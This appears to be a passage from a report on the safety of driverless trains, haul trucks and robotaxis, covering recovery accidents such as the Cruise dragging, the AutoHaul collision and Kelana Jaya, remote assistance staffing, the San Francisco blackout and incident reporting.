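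A truck that loses its steering on a motorway may have to stop in its lane. If that lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour and recovery takes half an hour, about 600 drivers have to notice the truck in time. Driving slowly to the next exit may be safer, but only if the truck can still steer, brake and detect other vehicles.

A train stopped on a **gradient** stays there only while its brakes hold. Without brakes on a 1% slope, it would accelerate at about 0.08 m/s², allowing for rolling resistance. The movement would be almost imperceptible at first, but the train would reach about 86 km/h after five minutes. ATSB's *Operator makes changes after Hunter banking locomotives run away and derail* describes two locomotives that began to roll while their crew was moving from one to the other. The crew got aboard but couldn't regain control, and the locomotives reached 114 km/h before they overturned.

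An emergency stop can hold a train for only a limited time. In November 2018 a communications fault triggered the emergency brakes on an ore train belonging to BHP, another mining company in the Pilbara. According to The New Daily (2019), those brakes would stop working after an hour or when the battery ran out. Mining Weekly's *BHP crew applied brakes to wrong ore train before runaway crash* reports that the maintenance crew worked on the wrong train. The faulty train ran for about 91 km with nobody aboard, at up to 162 km/h, before BHP deliberately derailed it. BHP acknowledged an electronic failure but said that applying the emergency brake in the cab, as its rules required, would have prevented the accident.

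### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs what happened next from two commissioned reports, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times run from the moment the taxi hit her:

- **0 seconds:** The taxi hits the woman at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her.
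- **1.78 seconds:** The taxi stops.
- **1.83 seconds:** It moves off again to pull over.
- **Within 5 seconds:** Remote assistance staff, who can advise the vehicle from a distance, connect to it. It is already pulling over.
- **5.8 seconds:** The software detects a slipping wheel and begins to slow the taxi.
- **8.8 seconds:** The taxi stops for good, having dragged the woman about 20 feet.

She survived with severe injuries. The taxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition by leaving the traffic lane, which would have been a sensible response to many minor collisions. Without the wheel slip, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

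According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Exponent found no broken or malfunctioning hardware or software. Backup brakes and computers wouldn't have helped, because the system was working but had misinterpreted the situation.

There was good reason for the taxi to remain stopped even without detecting the woman underneath. It had been tracking a pedestrian shortly before the impact and had braked for an object it treated as a possible person. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive driver would have known about the impact and investigated before driving on.

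Koopman recommends that a vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after detecting a collision, and not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian is clear. Remote staff connected about three seconds after the first stop, so even a short wait might have prevented the dragging, provided they understood the slightly delayed video. A waiting taxi can block traffic, but that is a poor reason to move it when someone may be underneath. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier blockages may have influenced Cruise's design.

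Information also travelled slowly within Cruise. Remote assistance staff had seen the taxi pulling over, but the incident team initially classified the crash as minor. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, an engineer first told colleagues across the company about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. When Cruise met the state and federal vehicle regulators later that day, it relied on a video to show the dragging and didn't mention the dragging aloud. Connection problems may have kept the regulators from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

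Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone, but it was working for Cruise and General Motors and didn't interview the regulators. Koopman advises assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Exponent's admission about what a human driver would have done is therefore more persuasive.

### Where automatic and manual working meet

The Cruise taxi restarted on its own, but in other accidents people had begun to take over from the automation. This has led some to claim that serious failures cluster at the boundary between automatic and manual operation.

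Recovering from a breakdown is plausibly riskier than normal operation. When everything works, the system tracks its vehicles and keeps them apart. After a breakdown, staff have to do part of that job with less information, using procedures they rarely practise. They may need an override, a command that lifts a normal protection, to let one vehicle approach another, and they may have to stand beside the machines. The collision at Urda followed this pattern, with controllers and drivers working by telephone after the automatic protection had failed.

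A case supports the claim only if the handover helped cause the accident. An accident that merely happened during a recovery is much weaker evidence.

### AutoHaul, 13 May 2024

AutoHaul's approval let ore trains run with no one on board, but crews still had to go out to trains that broke down. Just after midnight on 13 May 2024, an AutoHaul train hit a stationary part of another train about 80 km from Karratha. The impact affected 22 wagons and three locomotives, but nobody was hurt.

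The Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024) gives the most detailed account. At 8:05 p.m. the previous evening, an automated train with 240 loaded wagons broke in two after applying too much power over a crest. A crew took the front section away, leaving 222 wagons behind. Drivers in relief locomotives then waited for an "On-Site" override, which would let them approach and couple to the wagons.

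The union believes controllers sent the override to the wrong train, a loaded automated one to the south, which then ran into the back of the wagons. A supervisor has to check and approve each override. A driver who received an override would have 30 seconds to respond before the brakes came on, and would know to stop short of the disabled train, but this train had no driver. The union says the override was never meant for automated running, and that Rio Tinto had recently introduced it to prevent a repeat of a collision at Marandoo.

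*Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (MacNamara, 2024) quotes the first statements from Rio Tinto and the regulator, ONRSR. The statements conflict with the union's account and partly with each other.

| Question | Rio Tinto | ONRSR's first statement | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hit the stationary wagons? | An automated train | Reportedly, the train sent to recover them | A loaded automated train from behind |
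| Was anyone nearby? | No | – | Six workers |
| What went wrong? | Under investigation | Enquiries focused on the signalling and whether staff followed it | An override went to the wrong train |

The union's version of the first point is more likely. MacNamara notes that the moving train was reportedly carrying ore to port, which relief locomotives would not have been doing. ONRSR was passing on an early report rather than announcing a finding.

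The dispute over whether anyone was nearby may partly be about what "nearby" means. The union says the workers were at the northern end of the wagons, and the train hit the southern end. If 240 wagons and their locomotives are about 2.4 km long, the workers were roughly 2.2 km from the impact. But two of them had been aboard the disabled train, and the other four were within metres of it, preparing to couple locomotives to the wagons about to be hit. Rio Tinto's statement was at best misleading about the danger to them.

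The union's timeline also doesn't explain why nobody stopped the train. It puts the mayday call at about 12:10 a.m. and the collision at about 12:23. If both times are right, someone knew of a possible collision about 13 minutes before it happened. A loaded train needs well over 700 metres to stop, but it can do so in less time than that.

According to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024), Rio Tinto suspended the override during the investigation but said it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures were safe. The union took the suspension as tacit confirmation of its account. The suspension is weak evidence for that account, because a careful company would suspend a suspect procedure before knowing whether the procedure had caused the collision.

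The national transport investigator chose not to investigate, as Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reports. ONRSR was still investigating in July 2024 and doesn't appear to have published a result, so the union's explanation remains unconfirmed. If the union is right, the case strongly supports the claim about handovers, because a command designed for trains with drivers reached a train without one. If ONRSR's first statement was right, the collision still happened during a recovery, but mixing automatic and manual working may have had little to do with it.

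### The haul trucks that drove on

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* sets out the causes of a near miss at a Western Australian mine. A communications trailer failed and two autonomous haul trucks stopped, so the mine sent two operators to recover them manually.

The two trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system held trucks outside a protective "bubble" around each of those vehicles. Both trucks were still connected and were in "exception mode", a pause that could end at any time, rather than suspended. Staff, however, believed the trucks had lost communications and couldn't resume by themselves.

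Meanwhile, other staff were deactivating vehicles in the area, as instructed. When they deactivated the last one that had lost contact, its bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous orders. Each sounded its horn twice and drove forward while the operators were trying to board. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

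The trucks behaved as designed, since the software no longer held them once the bubble had gone. But they didn't detect the people about to board, and the operators hadn't checked the lights that showed each truck's mode. WorkSafe WA also criticises the fact that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls, and suggests that earlier communications problems may have made operators less alert to the danger. Unlike a driver returning to an ordinary parked truck, these operators had to work out why the trucks had stopped, and they got it wrong.

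### Kelana Jaya

The collision on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya metro line on 24 May 2021 injured far more people. *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (Mohsen, 2021) reports the official inquiry's findings as the transport minister presented them.

At 6:26 p.m. one of the two onboard control units on Train 40 failed. The operator took the passengers off and sent the train towards the depot under automatic control, using the second unit. The second unit failed at 8:13, and the train stopped between the KLCC and Kampung Baru stations, as it was designed to. The control centre then told a hostler, an employee who drives trains manually, to reset the units and drive the train to Dang Wangi station, where it could return to automatic running.

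The hostler drove Train 40 the wrong way, towards KLCC. Train 81 was waiting there with 213 passengers, held by a manual route reservation that kept the tunnel clear for the recovery. Malay Mail (2021) reports that after about 10 minutes, controllers released Train 81 without accurate confirmation that Train 40 was back under automatic control. The trains collided at 8:33, 20 minutes after Train 40 stopped. Sixty-four passengers went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries.

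The hostler hadn't reported the numbers that mark each section of track, so the control centre didn't know which way he was going. The minister said conditions in the tunnel might have made the numbers hard to identify, but that controllers should still have asked for them. The senior official who led the inquiry said there should have been a checklist, according to Selangor Journal.

Train 40 stopped safely when its equipment failed, and its passengers were in no danger from a second train while the reservation remained in place. The collision required both a manual movement in the wrong direction and a decision to let normal service resume. The accident fits the claim very well, though the transport ministry conducted the inquiry, and an outside body might have examined the equipment more closely.

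### A runaway with no system in charge

A coal train with nobody aboard ran away in the Hunter Valley, New South Wales, on 25 July 2026. It was a conventional train left unattended, with no automated system driving it, although Smith (2026) calls it "unmanned" in *Coal train derails in Upper Hunter*.

*Interim report reveals runaway coal train reached 90km/h in Hunter Valley* (Smith, 2026) summarises the state investigator's interim statement. The runaway train, with three locomotives and 96 wagons, ran for about 20 km and reached 90 km/h, although the accepted safe limit for a loaded coal train is 60 km/h. It stopped on an uphill stretch, then rolled backwards for 5 km and stopped again between two level crossings. The investigator has not yet established the cause.

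SBS's *Runaway Tas train ignored remote commands* describes a remotely controlled freight train in Tasmania that stopped responding while workers were loading it with cement. It rolled 21 km into Devonport, where the authorities deliberately derailed it, and two people were injured. The accident is not evidence against automated trains, since a working one could detect that it was moving without permission and apply its brakes. However, a system that had stopped responding could not do this, even if it were nominally in charge.

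### Is recovery over-represented?

The evidence for the claim may be skewed because people are present during a recovery, which makes an unexpected movement more likely to be reported. If two haul trucks pause and then drive on in an empty pit, no one is in danger or writes an incident report, but the same movement is a serious near miss when someone is climbing aboard.

Uneven reporting can distort comparisons of failure rates in recovery and normal running. Suppose a railway's trains spend 1% of their time in recovery, and 3 of its 10 reported failures happen then. Failures would appear to be about 42 times as frequent per hour in recovery as in normal running. But if staff report every failure during recovery and only one in 10 otherwise, the true ratio is about 4. If they report only one in 50 otherwise, failures are actually slightly less frequent per hour in recovery.

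Reporting bias is much less of a problem for severe accidents, because a company can't easily overlook a collision involving 22 wagons. But the number of recoveries is still missing. The union says trains regularly break apart where the AutoHaul train did, so crews have presumably recovered many such trains without a collision.

Some failures also happen without a handover. An empty AutoHaul train derailed in February 2024, and a Rio Tinto executive said the automated systems had "worked as required", according to Australian Mining Review. Auckland's automated carriers hit containers during normal automatic operation.

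Trains with drivers also hit stationary trains. Daily Cargo News reports that in July 2020 a coal train at the Port of Newcastle ran into another that had been disabled by repeated automatic braking linked to a brake fault. ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) describes a similar collision at BHP's Port Hedland yard, in which the driver had been sleeping badly. A fair test would compare recoveries on automated and conventional railways, including the number that went well.

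The objection weakens the claim that automation fails more often at handovers, since failures may be reported more often when people are present. It does much less to weaken the claim that failures there are more dangerous, because those people can be hurt. An operator doesn't need to establish whether failures are more frequent at handovers before protecting the people it sends out.

### Controls on recovery and restarting

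Before anyone approaches a stopped machine, staff need **proven immobilisation**, which means evidence that it can't move. The Office of Rail and Road's rules for unattended depots are a good model. They let staff board a train only when it and any other train on the same track are secured so they can't move, and visibly show this. A useful test, which the haul trucks would have failed, is whether the machine could move if communications returned or a controller pressed the wrong button. On a slope, the machine also needs brakes that hold without power for as long as recovery takes.

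Controllers need confirmation of a vehicle's identity before sending it an override. Suppose a controller selects the wrong train once in 1,000 overrides and a supervisor misses one such mistake in 10. If the two errors are independent, one override in 10,000 goes to the wrong train. But if both people rely on the same confusing screen, the supervisor may catch very few of the controller's mistakes.

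A stronger check would be a code visible only in the cab, which the driver would have to read to the controller before the system accepted an override. An override sent to an unattended train by mistake would then fail, because nobody would be aboard to read the code. The override should also expire after one movement, and the train should stop if nobody acknowledges the command. The BHP crew needed a similar check at the trackside, such as a number on the train that they had to read back before starting work.

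Approaching at low speed gives people a chance to correct mistakes about where a vehicle is. After an incident, the Office of Rail and Road allows the first unattended train through only if it can stop short of an obstacle that its own equipment detects. The driver of a recovery train pushing a failed one needs a camera view or an assistant at the front.

If two trains may be moving towards each other, each must be able to stop within half the distance its driver or detector can see. With 50 metres of visibility, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² after a one-second delay can travel at 33 km/h if the obstacle is stationary, but only at 22 km/h if it may be another train approaching under the same rule. Routinely running this slowly would delay a whole metro line, but it is reasonable for the few trains that enter a section where another train may be out of contact.

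Finally, someone should **make and record the decision to restart**. The Office already requires a written record after a detector stops an unattended train. For a recovery, the form should also require the failed vehicle's location, its direction of travel and the source of that information. At Kelana Jaya, a blank space for the track section number would have shown controllers that they didn't know it. The system should keep the protection in place until controllers enter these details. A controller in a hurry could still enter a guess, so where trackside equipment can detect the train independently, the system should check the entry against that equipment before releasing the protection.

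## Remote supervision and the people who remain

Control room staff, who may be hundreds of miles from the stopped vehicle, do most of the checks that make a recovery safe. Nearly every unattended operation keeps such staff. How much of the driver's safety work they still do depends on which of four jobs they have, and one person may do several of these jobs in a shift.

### Four remote jobs

Monitoring means watching for trouble. The Office of Rail and Road expects controllers to know when a train is running unattended. It also expects the train to raise an emergency alert if the voice link between any carriage and the control room fails. The European Union's supervisory function for autonomous machinery is also a form of monitoring.

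**Dispatch** means deciding where vehicles go and in what order, as dispatchers do for human drivers. **Remote assistance** means giving information or advice to an automated system that keeps control of the vehicle, for example by confirming that a road is closed. **Remote driving** means steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle from a distance.

| Job | What the person typically sees | What the person can command | If the link fails |
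|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Alarms, positions and some camera pictures | A stop, and a restart after checks | The vehicle may carry on, but nobody notices trouble |
| Dispatch | Orders, positions and delays | Destination, departure and priority | The vehicle finishes its last order and waits |
| Remote assistance | The surroundings of one vehicle | An answer or a suggested path | The vehicle must carry on or stop safely without an answer |
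| Remote driving | Live video from one vehicle | Steering, brakes and acceleration | The vehicle must brake by itself at once |

A slow link is most dangerous in remote driving. If video arrives 300 milliseconds late, a vehicle at 10 mph has moved 1.3 metres by the time the operator sees the image, and a truck at 65 mph has moved 8.7 metres. Remote driving is therefore best suited to recovering vehicles at low speed. The Office of Rail and Road allows a controller to drive a failed train remotely after its passengers have left, but only with a clear view of the track ahead and below a set speed.

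### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven developers of automated vehicles. Aurora, the only one running heavy trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that the design "does not allow for remote operation of Aurora's driverless trucks". Remote staff can make suggestions, and the truck follows one only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

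The table below draws on the companies' letters and on *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' answers.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it |
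| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, according to Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's staff may drive a car remotely only as a last resort. Waymo denies using remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. This looks a lot like remote driving, although Waymo had never used it outside training.

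Only Waymo gave a headcount. It has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, and roughly half of its assistants are in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that the assistants there need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo answers in its letter that they train in local road rules and that staff in the United States handle the most complex events, such as collisions.

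The delay on the communications link is only a small part of the time a vehicle waits for help. According to a letter from Waymo, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time a person needs to look at the scene. The letter doesn't give the longest wait, which matters more than the average if a vehicle is blocking a road.

Training and working hours for remote staff vary by company. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days. Waymo certifies its staff separately for each kind of request and retrains them every six months. May Mobility gives its staff 80 minutes of breaks in a day shift. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, which is longer than a truck driver's 11-hour driving limit. They aren't driving, but fatigue can also impair the advice they give.

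All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo and May Mobility also withheld details of any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part, calling the details confidential business information. Motional said it had no such incidents.

A company could publish how many answers changed what the vehicle did. This would be much more informative than a raw count of requests, which would arguably mislead because Waymo's cars resolve most of their own requests before anyone answers.

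The companies also claim that their vehicles reject dangerous advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after the car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A vehicle can reject a path that runs into a cyclist it has detected, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer when it requested help because its software's own assessment was uncertain.

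### Staffing for the average and for the surge

The average number of people handling requests is v × r × h, where v is the number of vehicles, r is requests per vehicle-hour and h is the mean handling time in hours.

Take an invented fleet of 200 driverless trucks. Each sends one request every two hours of driving, and each request takes three minutes to handle:

200 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 5 people.

Five people wouldn't be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and a queue would keep building up. Having eight seems to leave a comfortable reserve. A standard queueing formula predicts that about one request in six would have to wait, and those that did would wait a minute on average.

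If a storm floods parts of the road network and each truck needs help every 15 minutes of driving, 200 trucks in motion would send 800 requests an hour. Handling them would keep 200 × 4 × 0.05 = 40 people fully occupied. The eight people on duty can handle 160 requests an hour.

A truck that is already waiting sends no new requests, so the queue can't grow forever. But most of the fleet ends up in it. The staff release 160 trucks an hour, and each drives for a quarter of an hour before it needs help again, so only about 40 are moving at any time. Another eight are getting help, and the remaining 152 wait about 57 minutes each. If the unfamiliar problems also double the handling time, the wait rises to more than two hours.

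A small staff can serve a large fleet only because vehicles usually need help at different times. A software fault could make many of them need help at once, even in good weather, for example if an update made every truck mistake a common road sign for a closure.

Waymo's figures imply about 43 vehicles per remote assistant. If the whole fleet were on the road, each vehicle could get at most 84 seconds of human attention an hour. That may be enough on a normal day, but because Waymo hasn't published r, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the company could absorb.

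### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo director told city supervisors the cars had handled the early stages of the outage, but problems grew as it continued into the evening.

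*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo had disclosed less in January, when its representative told the state regulator only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

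The surge also overwhelmed the hotline that emergency services use to reach Waymo. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. In a filing with the state regulator, San Francisco counted three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response.

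Another implicit function of a driver is to hear a fire engine's siren and move out of its way. The control room was least able to do this when the city most needed it. Waymo and city officials agree that the company relies too much on emergency crews to move its disabled cars, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

Koopman, the vehicle-safety expert who analysed the Cruise accident, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is mostly fair, but the design also contributed, because cars that request confirmation at traffic lights that are out will send more requests when a city loses power.

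Waymo has since updated its software to give its cars more information about regional outages, which should reduce r. During the blackout, it also reduced v by telling cars to pull over and bringing them back to depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. Zoox plans to offer fewer robotaxis if its remote staff get too busy. A trucking company could do the same if its trucks had safe places to park.

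Another option is to let one person answer the same question for the whole fleet at once. This would shorten the queue, but a wrong answer would affect every vehicle. It also wouldn't clear a jam. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free them in a particular order. Container carriers stuck in a single lane would have the same problem.

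### More work for controllers

Automation can also give a control room more routine work. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation of GoA2 automation, in which a driver still supervises from the cab. Thirteen traffic controllers, six network controllers and seven drivers worked on a simulated line through Schiphol Airport, first with today's trains and then with automated ones. They rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

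When trains ran late, average workload rose from 2.8 to 3.6 for traffic controllers and from 2.2 to 3.3 for network controllers. Traffic controllers normally absorb a delay by changing when they set a route, but the automated trains followed the planned times, so network controllers had to revise the plan. In another scenario, with a police incident and a points failure, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Participants' trust in automation fell over the day, from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5.

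The experiment was small, technical faults interrupted some runs, and the planning software couldn't yet detect or resolve conflicts between trains. Better software might remove much of the extra work. But participants had already seen each scenario when they repeated it with automated trains, and they said this made it easier, so the order of the sessions may have hidden part of the increase.

The same project asked 519 European residents which grade of automation they would find most acceptable. GoA3 was the most popular at 47%, followed by GoA2 at 36%, GoA1 at 10% and GoA4 at 7%. Someone who likes GoA3 best might still board a GoA4 train, so this result doesn't support Dressler and colleagues' conclusion that only 7% accept unattended trains. On another question, 53% said they had no preference between a human driver and an automated one.

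Passengers' worries about unattended trains (GoA4) include the absence of staff, which matters much less on a container train. The survey is therefore better evidence about metros than about freight.

### Staying alert and in practice

People find it hard to watch a system that nearly always works. Dressler and colleagues cite research in which drivers supervising automated trains reported more fatigue and performed worse during long periods of monitoring, a decline psychologists call a vigilance decrement. The drivers in the Dutch simulation also expected boredom, reduced attention and a loss of skill. They have a personal interest in keeping the job as it is, but their worries fit the research.

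Tesla and Waymo avoid some of this problem by connecting remote staff to a vehicle only when it needs help. But the person hasn't seen what happened in the previous minute and has only seconds to understand the scene.

Remote operators can lose more of their skill as the automation improves. Suppose the hypothetical fleet of 200 trucks runs around the clock and each truck needs someone to drive it remotely once in 1,000 hours. The fleet then needs about 34 remote drives a week. If 34 operators share the work, each does about one a week. If the software improves so that trucks need a remote driver a tenth as often, each operator does about one every ten weeks, and it will probably be a difficult one.

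Remote crane operators may face the same problem, although the Dutch simulation didn't test them. An operator who finishes every move by hand stays in practice. Once the crane can finish most moves itself, the operator gets only the awkward ones, such as a container swinging in a strong wind, and has to judge the movement from a screen without feeling it in the cab. A terminal could have its operators do some ordinary moves by hand each shift, although this would slow the work slightly.

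### One room, many vehicles

A power failure, fire or faulty update in the control room may stop every vehicle that depends on it, whereas a truck driver's illness stops only one truck. A mistaken command can also reach a vehicle it wasn't meant for, as the union believes happened with the AutoHaul override.

A second control room helps with some of these failures, but not if both rooms use the same faulty software or every vehicle needs help at once. Waymo has four sites and automatically passes work between them. May Mobility and Motional each described a single site.

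A cyber attack can disable several sites at once. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the computers of the shipping company Maersk and halted many of the ports run by its subsidiary APM Terminals. One was Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam, where automated vehicles carry the containers and operators control the quay cranes from desks. Maersk put the cost at up to $300 million.

The best-known accounts of the NotPetya attack describe wiped computers, closed gates and queues of trucks, but contain little about how the machines came to rest. No injuries were reported, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that the machines would stop safely in every attack, because NotPetya destroyed data on ordinary computers and wasn't an attempt to move cranes or vehicles.

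This kind of attack should leave a vehicle stationary if it stops when it no longer receives orders, and if its brakes and safety circuits don't depend on the planning software. The terminal would still have hazards. A container might be hanging from a crane, and refrigerated containers might be warming up with nobody receiving their alarms. If a fire broke out, the control room might be unable to look up which containers held dangerous goods.

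Restarting could be more dangerous than stopping, because the restored records may show containers or vehicles in the wrong places while people are walking the yard to check them. The Office of Rail and Road expects operators of unattended trains to have a plan for proving that the system is safe after an attempted intrusion, and a port would need one too.

An attacker who sends false commands is a different danger, and the best protection is to limit what the control room can command. If Aurora's trucks really have no function for remote steering or braking, an intruder in its control room can't directly steer or brake them. Tesla's remote driving is useful for moving a stranded car, but an intruder could also exploit it, which makes the 10 mph limit important.

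### Removed or moved?

These companies have arguably removed their operators, since no person drives the vehicles and a remote staff of 70 couldn't drive 3,000 of them. If a truck stays safe when nobody answers its requests, the remote staff affect when the delivery arrives but not whether the truck hits someone.

Companies have arguably only moved their operators, since people still handle the situations that are hardest for the software, but from an office where the public can't see them. In a press release, Senator Edward J. Markey calls on the companies to be honest about their "reliance on human help". His office also argues that a vehicle that pulls over when it loses its connection must depend on the people at the other end. Pulling over shows that the vehicle may need them to continue its trip, but not that it needs them to stop safely.

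The same vehicle may still need a person for some tasks and not for others. A company could test this by cutting off all its remote staff at once, in simulation or on a closed site, and counting the vehicles that stop where they endanger someone. The San Francisco blackout was a rough version of this test. The cars mostly got through junctions where the traffic lights were out without anyone steering them, so Waymo had largely removed the driver from that task. Getting out of a fire engine's way still depended on a person in a control room, who had too many other requests to answer.

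## What the incident records show

Companies often defend unattended operation by citing the number of miles, trips or tonnes completed without a death. That claim is reliable only if someone is required to report accidents and someone also counts all the miles, trips or tonnes, including those without accidents. Without that count, nobody can calculate an accident rate.

### Who has to report what

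Railways have the broadest reporting duties. Australian operators notify ONRSR of derailments and collisions, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national investigator, decides whether to investigate. According to JTTRI, a transport research institute, Japanese operators must also tell the transport ministry about passenger trains delayed by 30 minutes or more, and about dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as a signal clearing a train to proceed towards an obstruction. The accidents that the Japan Transport Safety Board treats as serious include those that kill a passenger or crew member, or kill or injure at least five people.

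In the United States, an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles on public roads, whoever caused them. The agency publishes the reports, though companies can keep some details confidential. In France, the operator of an automated road service must write an annual safety report with a section on accidents, according to the *Guide d’application relatif au rapport annuel sur la sécurité* from STRMTG, the state's technical service for guided transport. STRMTG and the local prefect receive the report.

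Accidents inside ports and mines usually count as workplace injuries. British employers report deaths, serious injuries and some dangerous occurrences to the Health and Safety Executive. American mines report hours worked as well as injuries.

| Record | What the public can see | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Australian railways | National figures, and full reports on accidents that ATSB investigates | No public figure that pairs AutoHaul's accidents with its distance |
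| French metros | National totals for each type of event | Passenger trips and train-kilometres |
| American automated vehicles | Individual crash reports, with some details withheld | None, unless the company publishes its miles |
| British ports | Injury rates for whole industries | Workers |
| American mines | Injuries at each mine | Hours worked |

The exposure figures needed to calculate incident rates mostly exist where someone needed them for another purpose. Metros count passengers because they sell tickets, and employers count hours because they pay wages. Crash reports don't record the miles driven without a crash. Terminals count container moves for billing, but they don't normally publish them alongside the injuries in each yard.

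The choice of denominator can also reverse the result. Suppose a terminal has 300 workers and six injuries a year. After automation, it handles the same number of containers with 100 workers and three injuries a year. Injuries per container have halved, but injuries per worker have risen by half.

### AutoHaul's accidents

No public register lists the accidents of AutoHaul, Rio Tinto's driverless ore railway, so this list comes mostly from news reports.

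| Date | Accident | Cause, as far as anyone has said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2022 | 20 or 30 wagons derailed on the line from the Gudai-Darri mine | None published |
| 17 June 2023 | About 30 wagons derailed 20 km from Dampier | Probably the track, according to Rio Tinto |
| February 2024 | About 38 empty wagons derailed 120 km from Dampier | None published |
| 13 May 2024 | A train hit stationary wagons | Disputed, possibly a misdirected override |

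Reports differ on the number of wagons in the 2022 derailment. Mining Review's *Authority investigates driverless vehicle accident* gives 30, but AMSJ's *Mining giant investigates driverless vehicle accident* and a headline in Mining Monthly's *Australian Transport Safety Bureau* give 20. The press doesn't appear to have reported any AutoHaul accidents from 2025 or 2026, but there may have been some.

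The track is the most likely cause of the June 2023 derailment. Trains reports that Richard Cohen, who ran Rio Tinto's port and rail services, blamed "track geometry" within days and said there was "no link" to AutoHaul. The regulator also thought the safety systems had worked, according to Trains' *Investigation begins after autonomous ore train derails in Australia* (2023). In December 2015, before the railway was automated, an empty ore train derailed north of Tom Price, most likely because a small track misalignment grew as the train passed over it, according to ATSB's *Derailment of Rio Tinto train ND575, near Tom Price, Western Australia*.

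But bad track doesn't entirely rule out automation as a factor. A driver who feels a rough patch can report it before the next train arrives, so an investigator would want to know whether earlier AutoHaul trains had crossed the same spot and whether any onboard equipment had detected the defect. Cohen ruled out a link to automation while the company was still investigating.

Outsiders can't tell what track, wagons and automation each contributed to the derailments of September 2022 and February 2024. Rio Tinto said its automated systems had worked in the 2024 case, but a train with a working control system can still derail because of a broken wheel, a bad rail or a badly chosen braking command.

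The ATSB declined to investigate the 2022 derailment. AMSJ links this decision to the train's emergency brake having come on, and quotes the bureau's view that an investigation was unlikely to identify safety issues "that would provide public benefit". ONRSR sent staff to the site but said any further action would depend on how Rio Tinto responded to its own findings. Mining Monthly reports that the ATSB also left the May 2024 collision to ONRSR.

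An investigator with limited staff can reasonably skip a derailment that hurt nobody on a private railway. But then nobody outside the company knows when the brake came on, how far the train dragged its derailed wagons or whether any sensor had given a warning. A public investigation can also add to the company's explanation. After its 2018 runaway, BHP at first stressed that the crew hadn't followed the braking rule. ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022) also found weaknesses in how BHP managed changes and assessed risks, and in how clearly it had told drivers about a safety-critical step.

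Derailment counts alone don't show whether AutoHaul derails more often than driven ore trains. Engineering News' *Empty Rio Tinto iron ore train derails in Western Australia* notes that BHP and Fortescue, the other large iron ore miners in the region, have also reported derailments in recent years. Even with each company's train-kilometres, the comparison would be weak, because AutoHaul's three derailments are statistically compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 over the same period.

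### Kanazawa and the unattended metros

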